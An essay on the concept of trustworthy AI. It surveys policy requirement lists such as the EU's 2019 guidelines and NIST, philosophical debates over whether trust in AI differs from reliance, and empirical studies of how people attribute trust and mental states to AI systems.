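# Trustworthy AI as a Concept: Its Theoretical and Empirical Grounds

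## What calls for trustworthy AI ask for

"Trustworthy AI" means artificial intelligence that deserves the trust of the people who use it or are affected by it. Governments, companies and researchers have widely adopted the phrase since 2019. Most explain it with a requirements list, a published set of properties that a system must have, such as safety, fairness and transparency. They broadly agree that AI should be trustworthy, but they agree much less on what that involves.

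### The European guidelines of 2019

The best-known list comes from the European Union. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) and asked it for two documents, one on ethics and one on policy and investment, as Smuha recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group released a draft of the ethics document that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

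According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI has three components. It is lawful, meaning it complies with all applicable laws and regulations. It is ethical, meaning it respects ethical principles and values, presumably even where no law requires it. And it is robust, both technically and in its social environment, because a system built with good intentions can still do harm.

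Nobody could check a product against three adjectives, and the group went on to seven requirements. Suppose that a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications. The requirements would then ask for something like this:

- Human agency and oversight: people make informed decisions and keep control of the system. A loan officer can overrule the score.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reproducible, and has a fallback plan. If the scoring software fails, applications go to staff and nobody gets an automatic refusal.
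- Privacy and data governance: the operator protects personal data and has legitimate access to it. The bank does not buy applicants' browsing histories on the quiet.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI and get an explanation suited to them. A refused applicant learns that software scored her, and which facts counted against her.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all. Two applicants with the same finances do not get different scores because of their ethnic origin.
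- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people at large, future generations included. The bank takes account of the electricity that the software uses.
- Accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can obtain redress. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refused has somewhere to complain.

The group also drew up an assessment list to help organisations apply the requirements. After a trial from June to December 2019, it issued a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. Organisations use the list voluntarily to assess themselves, so the bank in the example would answer questions about its own software.

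The AI HLEG chose the word "trustworthy" over "lawful and ethical" partly for economic reasons. Its draft of December 2018 said that an ethical approach "will generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". It also said that Europeans would reap the full benefits of AI only if its makers ensured trustworthiness, and that ethics could inspire "a unique brand of AI" with which Europe might compete. This reasoning assumes that people will come to trust systems that meet the requirements, and that people who trust a system will adopt it. Either assumption could be wrong. One customer may refuse a fair and well-tested scoring system because she dislikes being judged by software, while another may put up with a system he distrusts because every bank in town uses it.

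### How the term spread

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that the recitals of the EU's AI Act refer back to the guidelines. The term "trustworthy AI" is also used well beyond European law. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identified seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists validity and reliability, security and resilience, and accountability and transparency among them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that President Biden issued an executive order promoting "safe and trustworthy AI", also in 2023, that President Trump later revoked it, and that many governments and major technology firms cite trust as a core principle.

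International standards bodies had their own list by 2020. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site on standards, quotes it as giving these examples: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. The selection differs noticeably from the European one, since it explicitly includes availability and usability but not fairness or human oversight.

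Industry has also adopted the vocabulary of trustworthy AI. In February 2026 the German industry association Bitkom held a workshop on how to put abstract principles such as trustworthiness into practice, and it built its guideline for companies, *Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026), around that problem. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis* (Ramon, Lucaj and colleagues, 2025) treats trustworthy AI as also being a market, with key players and investment trends.

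Despite their differences, the lists overlap a good deal. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research programme Responsible AI UK, finds an emerging consensus across the EU guidelines, the framework of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the British approach. The consensus centres on transparency, fairness, accountability, explainability, privacy, human oversight and robustness. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes a similar convergence and adds that authors typically expect a trustworthy system to have all the properties at once.

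People often use "trustworthy AI", "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" interchangeably. Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, see differences of emphasis. On their account, "ethical AI" stresses values such as fairness and justice, while "responsible AI" stresses accountability and governance while a system is being built and used. "Trustworthy AI" is the term used in policy and regulation, and they treat the other two as contributing to it. The word "trustworthy" also implies a second party who has to decide whether to trust the system, whereas one can call a system ethical, or a company responsible, without mentioning anybody else.

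### Trust and trustworthiness

A woman who is going away for two weeks gives her neighbour a key and asks him to feed her cat. She is the trustor and he is the trustee. She relies on him, meaning that she acts on the assumption that he will feed the cat and makes no other arrangements. She also trusts him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* defines trust, as a first approximation, as an attitude toward a trustee that involves some real vulnerability, and she is vulnerable because he could forget the cat or read her letters. She also relies on her freezer while she is away. Philosophers disagree about whether she trusts the freezer in the sense in which she trusts the neighbour, because they disagree about what trust adds to reliance.

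The neighbour is trustworthy if he deserves her trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, so either can exist without the other. She might trust him without knowing that he is careless, or withhold her trust because of a false rumour when he is in fact conscientious. His perceived trustworthiness is her own estimate of how trustworthy he is, whether or not it is right.

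The same holds for AI. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, discusses virtual assistants that speak with a human voice. The voice makes the assistant easier to trust but is no evidence that it deserves trust. A company could therefore increase trust in its product by changing only the voice. It could also spend years making a product safer and fairer, and the public might still reject it. "Build trust in AI" and "build trustworthy AI" are separate demands, though official documents often treat them as one. The guidelines that Reinhardt read mostly describe trust as something to build, gain, foster or increase, and only a few warn that people may trust too much.

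Keeping the two apart also helps with a puzzle about transparency, an item on nearly every list. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, an advocacy group's criticism of the European guidelines, argues that a distinguishing mark of trust is the willingness to rely on someone without being able, or needing, to check. Reinhardt similarly argues that someone who fully understood how a system works would have less need to trust it. If the woman puts a camera over the cat's bowl, she has less need to trust her neighbour. This counts against the idea that transparency always increases trust. But the camera footage is excellent evidence of whether the neighbour deserves trust, and a system's openness to inspection may matter for the same reason.

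### What researchers mean by the word

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how specialists, rather than governments, use the term at two leading conferences on the ethics of AI: the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). For this scoping review, a survey that maps how a field treats a topic, they collected every article from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness" outside its references. This gave them 83 articles from AIES, whose 2025 papers had not yet appeared, and 158 from FAccT. They dropped 6 extended abstracts and screened the other 235. To be included, an article had to contribute to understanding the trustworthiness of an algorithmic system, or treat it as part of a measure, a result or a main theme of discussion. They excluded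 literature reviews and articles that called for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it, and 43 papers remained.

Three of the researchers first coded a quarter of the papers independently. Their agreement was a moderate 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.91 after about two months of discussion. They sorted the definitions and conceptions of trustworthiness into seven themes.

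| Theme | What the papers discuss |
|---|---|
| Transparency as a foundation | Good explanations, open communication, systems that express uncertainty |
| Benchmarks, audits and compliance | Outside audits, certification labels, performance measures |
| Human-like appearance | Human-like descriptions of AI, users' one-sided "relationships" with it |
| Ethical considerations | Fairness, inclusive algorithms, respect for what users intend |
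| Wider society | Public opinion, regulation, accountability for harms |
| Justified reliance | Whether the system is reliable and robust enough to rely on |
| Established definitions | Models of trust from earlier research, definitions by standards bodies |

Mehrotra and colleagues see a basic tension between the papers that start from transparency and those that start from reliability. A diagnostic system might have been right in 99 cases out of 100 for ten years, though not even its makers can follow how it gets from input to output. This system falls short if trustworthiness comes from being able to see how a system works, but does very well if it comes from demonstrated performance. Adding properties to the lists will not settle the disagreement, because the lists already include both transparency and reliability.

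Of the characteristics named in an international standard on trustworthiness, transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, robustness in 4, and safety and reliability in 3 each. About two thirds of the articles collected came from a conference with "accountability" and "transparency" in its name, and researchers who work on safety under other headings would not have entered the sample. The counts therefore reflect how this particular community uses the word "trustworthy". It seldom mentions safety in that context, even though official lists put safety near the top.

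The reviewers also find gaps in the papers. Few discuss who gets to define the criteria or whose harms count as significant. The papers give little attention to corporate governance, market incentives, or how trust erodes or recovers after a failure. Many treat regulations as a checklist, which the reviewers fear could encourage ethics washing, the use of ethical language to avoid real obligations. Of the 43 papers, 34 offer no explicit procedure for verifying or validating their claims about trustworthiness. By this the reviewers mean confirming with objective evidence that a system has the properties in question, and confirming it again under real conditions of use.

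### Does the word cover too much?

Reinhardt thinks the guidelines have overloaded the notion of trustworthiness. She merged the samples of five earlier overviews, added further documents and removed duplicates, which left roughly 100 guidelines and frameworks from public bodies, companies and research institutions. These link trustworthiness to transparency, reliability, safety, privacy and fairness, as one would expect, but also to economic growth, women's economic empowerment and the good of ecosystems. She found no single principle cited throughout the corpus as what makes AI trustworthy.

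Reinhardt argues that guideline writers use "trustworthy" to cover nearly everything they consider good. Some of these goods conflict, since the same entity cannot have both full transparency and full privacy. The guidelines rarely include a rule for resolving such conflicts, so developers must decide which principle to set aside and can choose whichever suits them. A user who is told that a system is trustworthy then cannot know which principles its developers applied and which they set aside. In her view, this makes the word a buzzword that researchers cannot make precise enough to guide a design or a test. She compares the result to a mythical land of plenty, where everything is available at any time without conflict. She mentions three ways out without choosing between them: guideline writers could cut the list sharply, rank the principles strictly so that a higher one always prevails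 over a lower one, or stop applying the notion of trustworthiness to AI.

Broad lists of principles can be defended on several grounds. A hundred documents, some about health care and others about consumer products, can hardly be expected to agree on every principle, and the main lists do now share a core. *Keep Trusting*, a defence of the notion of trustworthy AI by Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues, concedes that there is no consensus on what makes a system trustworthy but finds this understandable, since the discussion is young and the technology changes fast. Nor is breadth a fault in itself. A roadworthy car needs sound brakes, tyres and lights, which have little in common, yet inspectors can test each one and still use the word "roadworthy" without difficulty. Reliance on an AI system can go wrong in many ways, so a list that covers them will be long. Mehrotra and colleagues have doubts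 about checklists, but they observe that presenting trustworthiness as a matter of compliance can help secure a budget for it inside a company.

These replies answer the complaint that the lists are long better than they address conflicts between the items. A fuller explanation of a loan decision may reveal more about other customers, whereas good brakes do not make a car's lights worse. Roadworthiness also has a clear purpose, which is to move people without injuring them, so an inspector can tell that brakes belong on the list and paint colour does not. Many lists of AI requirements lack a comparable purpose, and agreement about the items does not provide one.

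*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* contains one possible account, that trustworthiness concerns whether reliance on a system is justified for its intended use. The weight of each property would then depend on that use. Accuracy might matter most in a system that reads X-rays, and fairness in one that scores loans. This account would probably also shorten the lists of properties. For example, the electricity that an X-ray system consumes has no bearing on whether a radiologist may rely on its readings, even if it matters for other reasons. Keeping environmental well-being on the list would require either counting the whole public among those who trust the system or explaining its connection to trust in some other way.

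### Reasons and evidence

These disputes raise two questions. The first, a theoretical one, is what makes a property belong on the list. Fairness is plainly good in a loan system, but so are many properties, such as low cost, that have no obvious connection with deserving trust. A theoretical grounding for the list would explain why fairness makes the system more worthy of trust and low cost does not.

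The other question is empirical and has two parts. What would show that a particular system has a property on the list? And if it has the property, do people trust it more, or closer to as much as they should? The expert group's hope of wider adoption depends on the answer about trust, but the evidence that these properties increase trust is weaker than the guidelines' confidence would suggest. In a summary of research on the subject, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that people often assume explainability and transparency promote trust, while evidence of how such features affect users' perceptions is limited and unclear.

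What we should require of trustworthy AI is a separate question from what people trust or whether a particular system meets the requirements. If a survey found that people trust assistants with warm voices, that would not be a reason to require warm voices. Similarly, a philosopher's proof that fairness should be required would not establish whether a bank's software is fair.

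## Trust, reliance and whether an AI system can be trusted

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier used a story about Immanuel Kant to distinguish trust from reliance. Kant is said to have taken his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours in Königsberg could set their clocks by it. They relied on him to pass at the usual hour. If he had slept in, their clocks would have been wrong, but they could hardly have accused him of letting them down. A woman who left her key with a neighbour so that her cat would be fed, and came home to find it starving, could make that accusation because she had trusted the neighbour.

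Most philosophers who write about trust conclude that it is reliance plus something more. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, calls this the standard view in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies the social side of knowledge. Whether anyone can trust an AI system depends largely on what that something more is.

### What trust adds to reliance

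Russell Hardin, a political theorist, explained what trust adds to reliance in terms of the trustee's interests. On his account, a person trusts someone when she believes that the other's interests include her own, usually because the other wants the relationship to continue. For example, a fishmonger who hopes a customer will return next Friday has his own reason to care whether her fish is fresh.

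Baier thought that people who trust someone rely on that person's goodwill towards them, not merely on his habits or fears. Karen Jones developed the idea in 1996. She described trust as an attitude of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that knowing someone depends on her will itself incline that person to do what is needed.

Other philosophers explain trust in terms of normative expectations. The woman may predict that her neighbour will feed the cat, as she might predict rain. On a normative account, she trusts him only if she holds him to it, so that he wrongs her if he forgets. Katherine Hawley's well-known version explains trust in terms of commitments that the trustee has and will meet.

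*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) contrasts goodwill and normative accounts of trust with a simpler "rational" account, in which the trustor only predicts what the trustee will do and the trustee's motives are irrelevant. Hardin's view is close to the rational account because he treats interests mainly as grounds for prediction.

### Hard cases

Richard Holton pointed out in 1994 that a confidence trickster may depend entirely on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Suppose he tells a pensioner that he has lost his wallet and needs the fare to his daughter's hospital bed. He is counting on her to be kind and to be moved by the thought that he depends on her, which was Jones's further condition, but we would not say that he trusts her. A normative account explains this case better, because the trickster does not believe that she owes him the fare and so has no grievance if she refuses.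 Holton's own solution was that to trust someone is to rely on her while being ready to feel betrayed if she fails and grateful if she does not.

Goodwill also seems unnecessary for trust in some cases. A patient can trust a surgeon to operate on her as carefully as on anyone else, even if the surgeon plainly dislikes her.

Nancy Potter's example of the sexist employer, which Ryan takes up, is a problem for several accounts of trust. The employer treats the women who work for him well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him as long as the law stays in force. If trust were merely prediction from a good record, they could also trust him, and Ryan thinks this shows that the prediction account describes reliance, not trust. Hardin could reply that the employer's interests merely coincide with those of his staff and do not include them. This reply is a little awkward,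 since the fishmonger also acts out of self-interest. Goodwill accounts exclude the employer without any changes. Normative accounts do not, because the women believe he ought to treat them well and would rightly resent it if he did not. To exclude him, they must add that the trustee acts *because* he ought to, as Ryan's version does by requiring a commitment to the relationship.

A toddler whose father carries her downstairs has no view about whether his interests include hers, and no concept of obligation. If she trusts him, accounts that require the trustor to hold such beliefs are too demanding. Baier thought that a theory of trust had to cover infants, and Jones's account of trust as an attitude of optimism comes closest to doing so, since a child can have feelings about someone long before she can form a theory about him. One could deny that the toddler trusts in the full sense, but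 adults also trust without the evidence that a prediction would require. Ryan, following Onora O'Neill, gives the example of people who sign a peace treaty with, or grant an amnesty to, those who have broken their trust before.

People's reactions to failure also help to identify trust. Ryan treats the possibility of betrayal as a mark of trust. When a computer does not start, a lift is out of order or a dog left alone tears up the sofa, the owner or user may be disappointed but has not been betrayed. This works well as a rough guide, but "betrayal" is too strong a word for some failures of trust, such as when a colleague trusted to bring milk for the office coffee forgets it and causes annoyance. People also sometimes feel betrayed when nobody has wronged them. The test should therefore be whether a complaint *against the trustee* would be fitting.

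None of the three accounts handles all of these cases without changes. But goodwill and normative accounts both make trust depend on why the trustee acts, and that condition is hard for AI systems to meet.

### The argument that nobody can trust an AI system

Ryan's definition of trust has five parts. One person trusts another to do something when she is confident that he will do it, believes he is competent, is vulnerable to what he does, may feel betrayed if he fails, and believes he has the right kind of motive. For example, if an enthusiastic but unfit friend promises to climb Everest with her, she may believe he is sincere, but she cannot trust him to reach the summit because he lacks the competence.

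AI systems have no trouble with the first three parts. Passengers can be confident that a self-driving car will get them home, the car may well be competent to do so, and they are certainly vulnerable to it. Ryan locates the failure in betrayal and motive. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A person can trust something, and not merely rely on it, only if it can act from goodwill or bear moral responsibility for what it does.
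2. AI systems can do neither.
3. People can therefore only rely on AI systems, and anyone who thinks that she trusts one has misplaced her trust.
4. Nothing can be worthy of trust unless it is the kind of thing that people can trust, so "trustworthy AI" is a category mistake, like asking what colour the number seven is.

Ryan defends the premise about AI in two steps. First, goodwill requires the ability to care, and caring involves feeling something about how things turn out. Engineers can program a system to imitate an emotional reaction, but on Ryan's view nothing matters to the system. Second, a trustee who bears responsibility must understand what someone has entrusted to them, be free to refuse it, and be someone who can appropriately be blamed. For example, if a friend asks for secrecy and then reveals that he has a politician locked in his basement, a morally responsible person can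 see that she should break the confidence. Narrow AI, which is built for a limited task, lacks this capacity.

Ryan also borrows a story from Herman Tavani, who imagines ordering the robot chauffeur of an autonomous car to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses, since its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani would feel let down, but he thinks it would be unfair to call this betrayal because the robot's program left it no freedom to do otherwise. The story gives only limited support to the claim that machines cannot betray, because a human chauffeur who refused on the same grounds might not have betrayed him either. And if a machine cannot betray because it is not a moral agent, then its inability to betray and its lack of motive are not two separate failures, since the lack of moral agency explains both.

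Several others had reached similar conclusions. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt, writing on medicine in 2019, called applying trust to AI a category error. Joshua Hatherley argued in 2020 that medical AI can be reliable but is not something anyone can trust, and he feared that relying on it for care would reduce trust between patients and clinicians. Freiman recounts that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the European expert group, called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson holds that trust exists only between peers, and that people and AI systems are not peers.

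The argument does not imply that AI is bad. If it is sound, "untrustworthy AI" is as confused a term as "trustworthy AI", and a bank can still want a fair and secure scoring system. Ryan recommends speaking of reliable AI. People can still trust the humans involved. Users of the auction site eBay, for example, rely on its software and trust the company. The practical worry is that calling machines trustworthy makes them look like responsible parties and draws attention away from the companies that make and use them.

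On the accounts of Baier and Jones, trust depends on what the trustor expects of the trustee, and she can be wrong. Someone who believes that her chatbot is fond of her may have exactly the attitude Jones describes. The argument that people cannot trust AI systems therefore does not rule out that they sometimes do. It shows at most that such trust is never fitting, and critics of the argument have to answer that claim.

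### Trust without a moral agent

The premise that trust requires goodwill or responsibility is easiest to challenge by counterexample. Freiman reports three counterexamples from Braun, Bleher and Hummel, who argue that people trust prostheses, guide dogs and institutions.

The prosthesis example will persuade only people who are already convinced, since Ryan can call it reliance. A guide dog is attached to its owner and seems to respond to her dependence on it, though nobody would morally blame it for a mistake. If she can trust the dog, goodwill is enough for trust, even without moral responsibility. A hospital, by contrast, has no feelings, but it has duties that a court can enforce, and patients complain of betrayal when it conceals its errors. Ryan acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether people can trust an organisation itself or only its members. If they can trust the organisation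 itself, a trustee need not have feelings. The examples therefore weaken the claim that a trustee needs an inner life, but they do little to show directly that AI systems can be trusted, since a tumour detector has neither the dog's affection nor the hospital's duties.

Giacomo Zanotti and his colleagues defend trustworthy AI by denying that trust in AI has to be the same thing as trust between people, which they accept may require motives and obligations. They propose two notions of trust with a common core. In both, the trustee must be reliable, but reliability is not enough, and trust gives the trustor some assurance when she is vulnerable and cannot be certain how the trustee will behave.

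Their example of trust between people is a colleague, Jessie, who holds a rickety ladder while someone else climbs it. Jessie might get distracted or even let go on purpose, but her moral obligation not to do so gives the climber a form of guarantee. With AI, features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy have to provide the assurance. Zanotti and colleagues point to software that detects skin cancer and matches or outperforms doctors in tests. Some such systems do markedly worse on dark skin, so a patient with dark skin has reason to ask for more than a good average score.

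They also explain why the special notion should cover AI and not lifts or thermostats. AI systems take part in important decisions, act with considerable independence, and often work in ways nobody can follow. In these respects they are more like people than lifts or thermostats are.

The charge of nonsense does not apply to this proposal, because showing that a new notion differs from an old one does not refute it. But Ryan can agree that the software should work on dark skin and still ask what this has to do with trust. The answer depends on the common core, whose third part is less substantial than it seems. Jessie's obligation is a guarantee because she recognises it and it governs what she does. Fairness in a skin-cancer system is a property that engineers have built in and inspectors may have confirmed, so the patient's assurance comes from these people. Zanotti himself has since argued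 that the ethics of AI should focus on making systems trustworthy rather than on getting people to trust them.

C. Thi Nguyen rejects this premise for objects in general, including AI. He thinks people have always directed one form of trust at objects. A climber who trusts her rope accepts without further thought that it will hold, and she tends to brush aside doubts when they arise. Nguyen calls this an unquestioning attitude. People take it towards online calendars, the ground under their feet and each other. It makes them vulnerable in a particular way, because they have made the thing part of how they act. A violinist whose bow breaks mid-concert, for example, feels something much stronger than the irritation of a person whose lift is out of order.

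On this account, people can trust AI systems, and anyone who follows a navigation app without looking at road signs already does. But the account has odd results for trust between people. It implies that the citizens of Königsberg trusted Kant after all, provided they had stopped wondering whether he would come. It also implies that someone who keeps an eye on another person doesn't trust him, although a mother may trust her son with the car and still look out of the window when he is due back.

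Nguyen's account is also harder to reconcile with the official lists than one might expect. The European guidelines require human oversight, so someone must keep asking whether the system is right. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, that person should not trust the system, however well it works. A patient or loan applicant might still trust it, but that trust would be reasonable partly because the overseer keeps questioning the system.

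### Choosing a concept of trust

The two sides seem to be using one word for two things. Viehoff, a philosopher who examined the dispute in 2023, suggests treating it as a problem in conceptual engineering, which asks which concept people should have as well as which one they have now. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto because the definition fitted the best theories of how planets form. New technology often creates the need to rethink a concept. Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, calls such technologies "conceptually disruptive" and gives the example of chatbots, whose output makes people decide what they mean by creativity.

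Viehoff proposes four tests that a useful concept of trust must pass. Viehoff also compares two kinds of account, those on which only agents can be trusted and those that allow trust in objects, above all Nguyen's.

| What the concept must do | If only agents qualify | If trust is an unquestioning attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trust from reliance | Trust adds an expectation of goodwill, or of a duty met | Trust adds that the trustor has stopped checking |
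| Explain why trust can be rational and how it supports cooperation | People respond to being counted on, so trust can help to bring about what it hopes for | Nobody can check everything, and people who stop checking get more done |
| Make sense of the feelings when trust fails | Betrayal and resentment | Shock when something that a person had built into her life gives way |
| Make sense of distrust, as more than an absence of trust | The trustor believes that someone has a commitment but will not count on him to keep it | The trustor keeps monitoring and questioning |

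Viehoff concludes that neither side wins. He doesn't think the test about feelings favours agents, even though a rope cannot literally betray anyone, because ordinary breaches of trust between people often produce no sense of betrayal either. He suggests that all failures of trust share a sudden reversal of what the trustor had taken for granted, which objects can also cause. This seems too generous to objects. When the neighbour forgets the cat, the woman is surprised, but she also has a claim against him. A concept of trust that covers only the surprise leaves out what made the Kant story instructive.

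Whichever concept of trust people use, mistakes arise only when they don't all use the same one or don't know which one they are using. Sally Haslanger gives the example of a school that sends letters to "parents". The teachers would probably say the word means the child's biological mother and father, but in practice they use it for whoever looks after the child. Critics such as Ryan fear a similar mismatch over AI. People might begin to apply "trust" to machines, as Nguyen allows, while still assuming, as they would of a person they trust, that the machine means well and can take the blame.

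Dorsch and Deroy tested part of this in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*. In their online study, 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then judged three scenarios involving AI in cars and filled in a questionnaire on their attitudes. The label made no significant difference to how they judged the scenarios, but those who had read about "trustworthy" AI rated the technology slightly higher on human-like trust, specifically on benevolence. That a single word had this effect gives the critics some support, but the study does not show that anyone excused a manufacturer as a result. Viehoff cites other research in which people who were willing to judge whether robots were trustworthy were no more likely to hold the robots fully responsible.

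Viehoff's main reply is that the critics overlook distrust. If AI is not the kind of thing people can trust, they cannot distrust it either, and can only decline to rely on it. Declining is often no use to them. A woman whose benefit claim goes through fraud-detection software never chose to rely on the software and cannot opt out of it. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that good design alone should not convince people like her to trust a system if the social context gives them reason to think that others are using it against their interests. Their distrust may then be justified and even necessary. Viehoff thinks that being able to express distrust is worth the risk that people will sometimes be too trusting, and that public distrust may also prompt designers to do better.

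The example is also consistent with Ryan's view, because the claimant's reason for distrust comes from the agency that uses the software, and Ryan has never denied that people can distrust an agency. The case for distrusting the software is stronger where nobody knows whom to suspect, for instance when several companies built it and no one in the benefits office can say how it works. Viehoff leans towards a middle position, on which people can trust a system but also expect it to serve the purpose it ought to serve. That would keep the claim that Nguyen's account gives up, but it would still need to specify whom the claim is against.

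### What people are willing to say

If trust in AI were nonsense in the strict sense, speakers might be expected to notice. Landes, Claessens and Everett tested this in a 2026 preprint, summarised in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026). Participants reported that "I trust the AI" makes sense and is natural to say, but did not say the same of "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". The findings also suggest that people think of AI as something that can have good intentions.

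The participants grouped AI with people rather than with the moon in their judgments about trust. The moon is about as reliable as anything in nature, and sailors plan by its tides, so the participants were evidently not using "trust" to mean "count on". Nor did "I trust the AI" strike them as "I trust the number five" did, which is evidence against the claim that the phrase is gibberish. The result is slightly awkward for Nguyen, whose account extends trust to the ground beneath our feet. But most people have no practical dealings with the moon, so a question about the ground would test his account better.

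Everett and colleagues rightly separate how people use the word "trust" from the philosophical question of whether AI can be trusted. A sentence can sound natural and still be false, as when people used to say that the sun went round the earth. If participants accept "I trust the AI" because they believe that AI can have good intentions, and it cannot, then they are making a common error. They are using "trust" in its ordinary sense but applying it to the wrong thing, and Ryan's argument explains why. If they accept the sentence without that belief, they may be using a broader concept of trust, but the result does not show that the broader concept is better.

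People also use the word "trust" in different ways, so philosophers have no single everyday concept to consult. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) surveyed African respondents, who briefly described what trust meant to them in answer to a question that did not mention AI. Twenty-nine described trust as directed only at human beings, while a few used phrases such as "human or machine". One described it as a readiness to accept a result or advice from a person or system "without superfluous questioning", which is very close to Nguyen's account.

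People's beliefs about AI also change with how others present it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants watched a short video presenting language models, the systems behind chatbots, as companions. Others watched a video presenting them as machines or as tools, or watched no video. All participants then rated how far such models possess 40 mental capacities. Those who had seen the companion video credited the models with more developed thought and emotion than the other groups did. If a video can change people's beliefs about the models without changing the models, polling people is a poor way to find out what the models are capable of.

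### Systems that state intentions and apologise

Ryan was writing in 2020 about narrow AI and set more general systems aside as speculative. Unlike a tumour detector, a chatbot will readily produce sentences such as "I'll be careful with this" or "I'm sorry, I should have warned you", on almost any subject. People use such sentences to express goodwill and accept responsibility, the two things that AI is supposed to lack, so the premise that it lacks them should be re-examined.

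A language model's apology is weak evidence of goodwill. Holton's trickster also says that he means well. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of apologies, and developers then train them to be polite, so one would expect them to apologize whether or not anything in them corresponded to regret. Mark Coeckelbergh has suggested that machines which appear to people as social partners can be objects of a "quasi-trust", for which the appearance is enough. Ryan answers that trust resting on an appearance is misplaced. The suggestion does seem hopeless as an account of what *deserves* trust, because the trickster would also qualify.

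A system's behaviour is a better guide to its trustworthiness than its words. Ryan described a machine's emotional reactions as pre-defined responses, but this fits a language model badly, since no programmer wrote down when it should apologise. If a chatbot checked a dosage more carefully when a user mentioned that the medicine was for a small child, whether or not anyone was monitoring it, it would be doing something like what Jones asks of a trustworthy person, who takes the fact that others count on her as a reason to do what they count on her for. Training may have made the chatbot behave this way, but not quite as the law makes the sexist employer behave. The employer would act differently if he dared, whereas a trained system need not be suppressing a contrary wish. Parents also teach kindness with praise and scolding, and people don't usually conclude that their children's kindness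 is fake.

Whether an AI system that carefully checks dosages has the goodwill needed for trust depends on what trust requires. If it requires felt concern, as Ryan thinks, the question is whether the system is conscious, which its careful checking does not settle. If a steady disposition to give weight to the user's interests is enough, researchers could test for it experimentally, and some systems might have it. Georg Starke and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that machines can have intentions in a weak sense that leaves room for trust in them.

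Responsibility looks much harder for a chatbot to supply. When a person apologises, she accepts blame, commits to doing better and exposes herself to consequences if she does not. A chatbot has no money, liberty or reputation to lose, and whether it does better next time depends on whether the company has arranged for it to retain the correction. Its "I'm sorry" commits nobody to anything unless the company takes on that commitment. On a normative account of trust, the premise that AI lacks what a trustee needs therefore still largely holds for chatbots.

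Philosophical work from 2025 has tended to question the inference that an AI system is merely an object of reliance because it is not a moral agent. In *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Moral Dimension in human-AI Interactions*, Donati argues against dismissing trust in AI as misplaced, but also against applying the full notion of trust between people to it. In her view, dealings with such systems have a moral complexity that reliance on inanimate objects lacks. *Trusting as a Moral Act* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Tübingen, keeps moral responsibility at the centre of trust but still allows trust in AI, by treating a system as a tool together with the people around it. The system's trustworthiness then depends on what it can do and on how those people represent its abilities. An automatic apology would seem to be part of that representation, so a chatbot that expresses regret and promises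 improvement is less trustworthy for having apologised if the company has made no provision for either.

Everett and colleagues note that sincerity, which perhaps mattered little for earlier algorithms, has become important to people's trust in chatbots, partly because chatbots have a reputation for "lying". But believing that a machine has an inner life does not appear to make people follow its advice. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 participants rated a language model's capacity for consciousness and other mental states, then made decisions that they could revise after seeing its advice. Participants who attributed more consciousness to the model were no more likely to take its advice, and those who attributed more capacity for experience to it were somewhat less likely to. Those who considered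 it more intelligent were more likely to take its advice.

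## Trustworthiness as keeping commitments or fulfilling a function

If a trustee must have goodwill or bear moral responsibility to be trustworthy, a tumour detector cannot be trustworthy, however well it works. Some philosophers and computer scientists avoid this conclusion by defining trustworthiness without referring to the trustee's mental states. On their definitions, a trustworthy system meets the commitments somebody has made about it, or does the job that systems of its kind exist to do.

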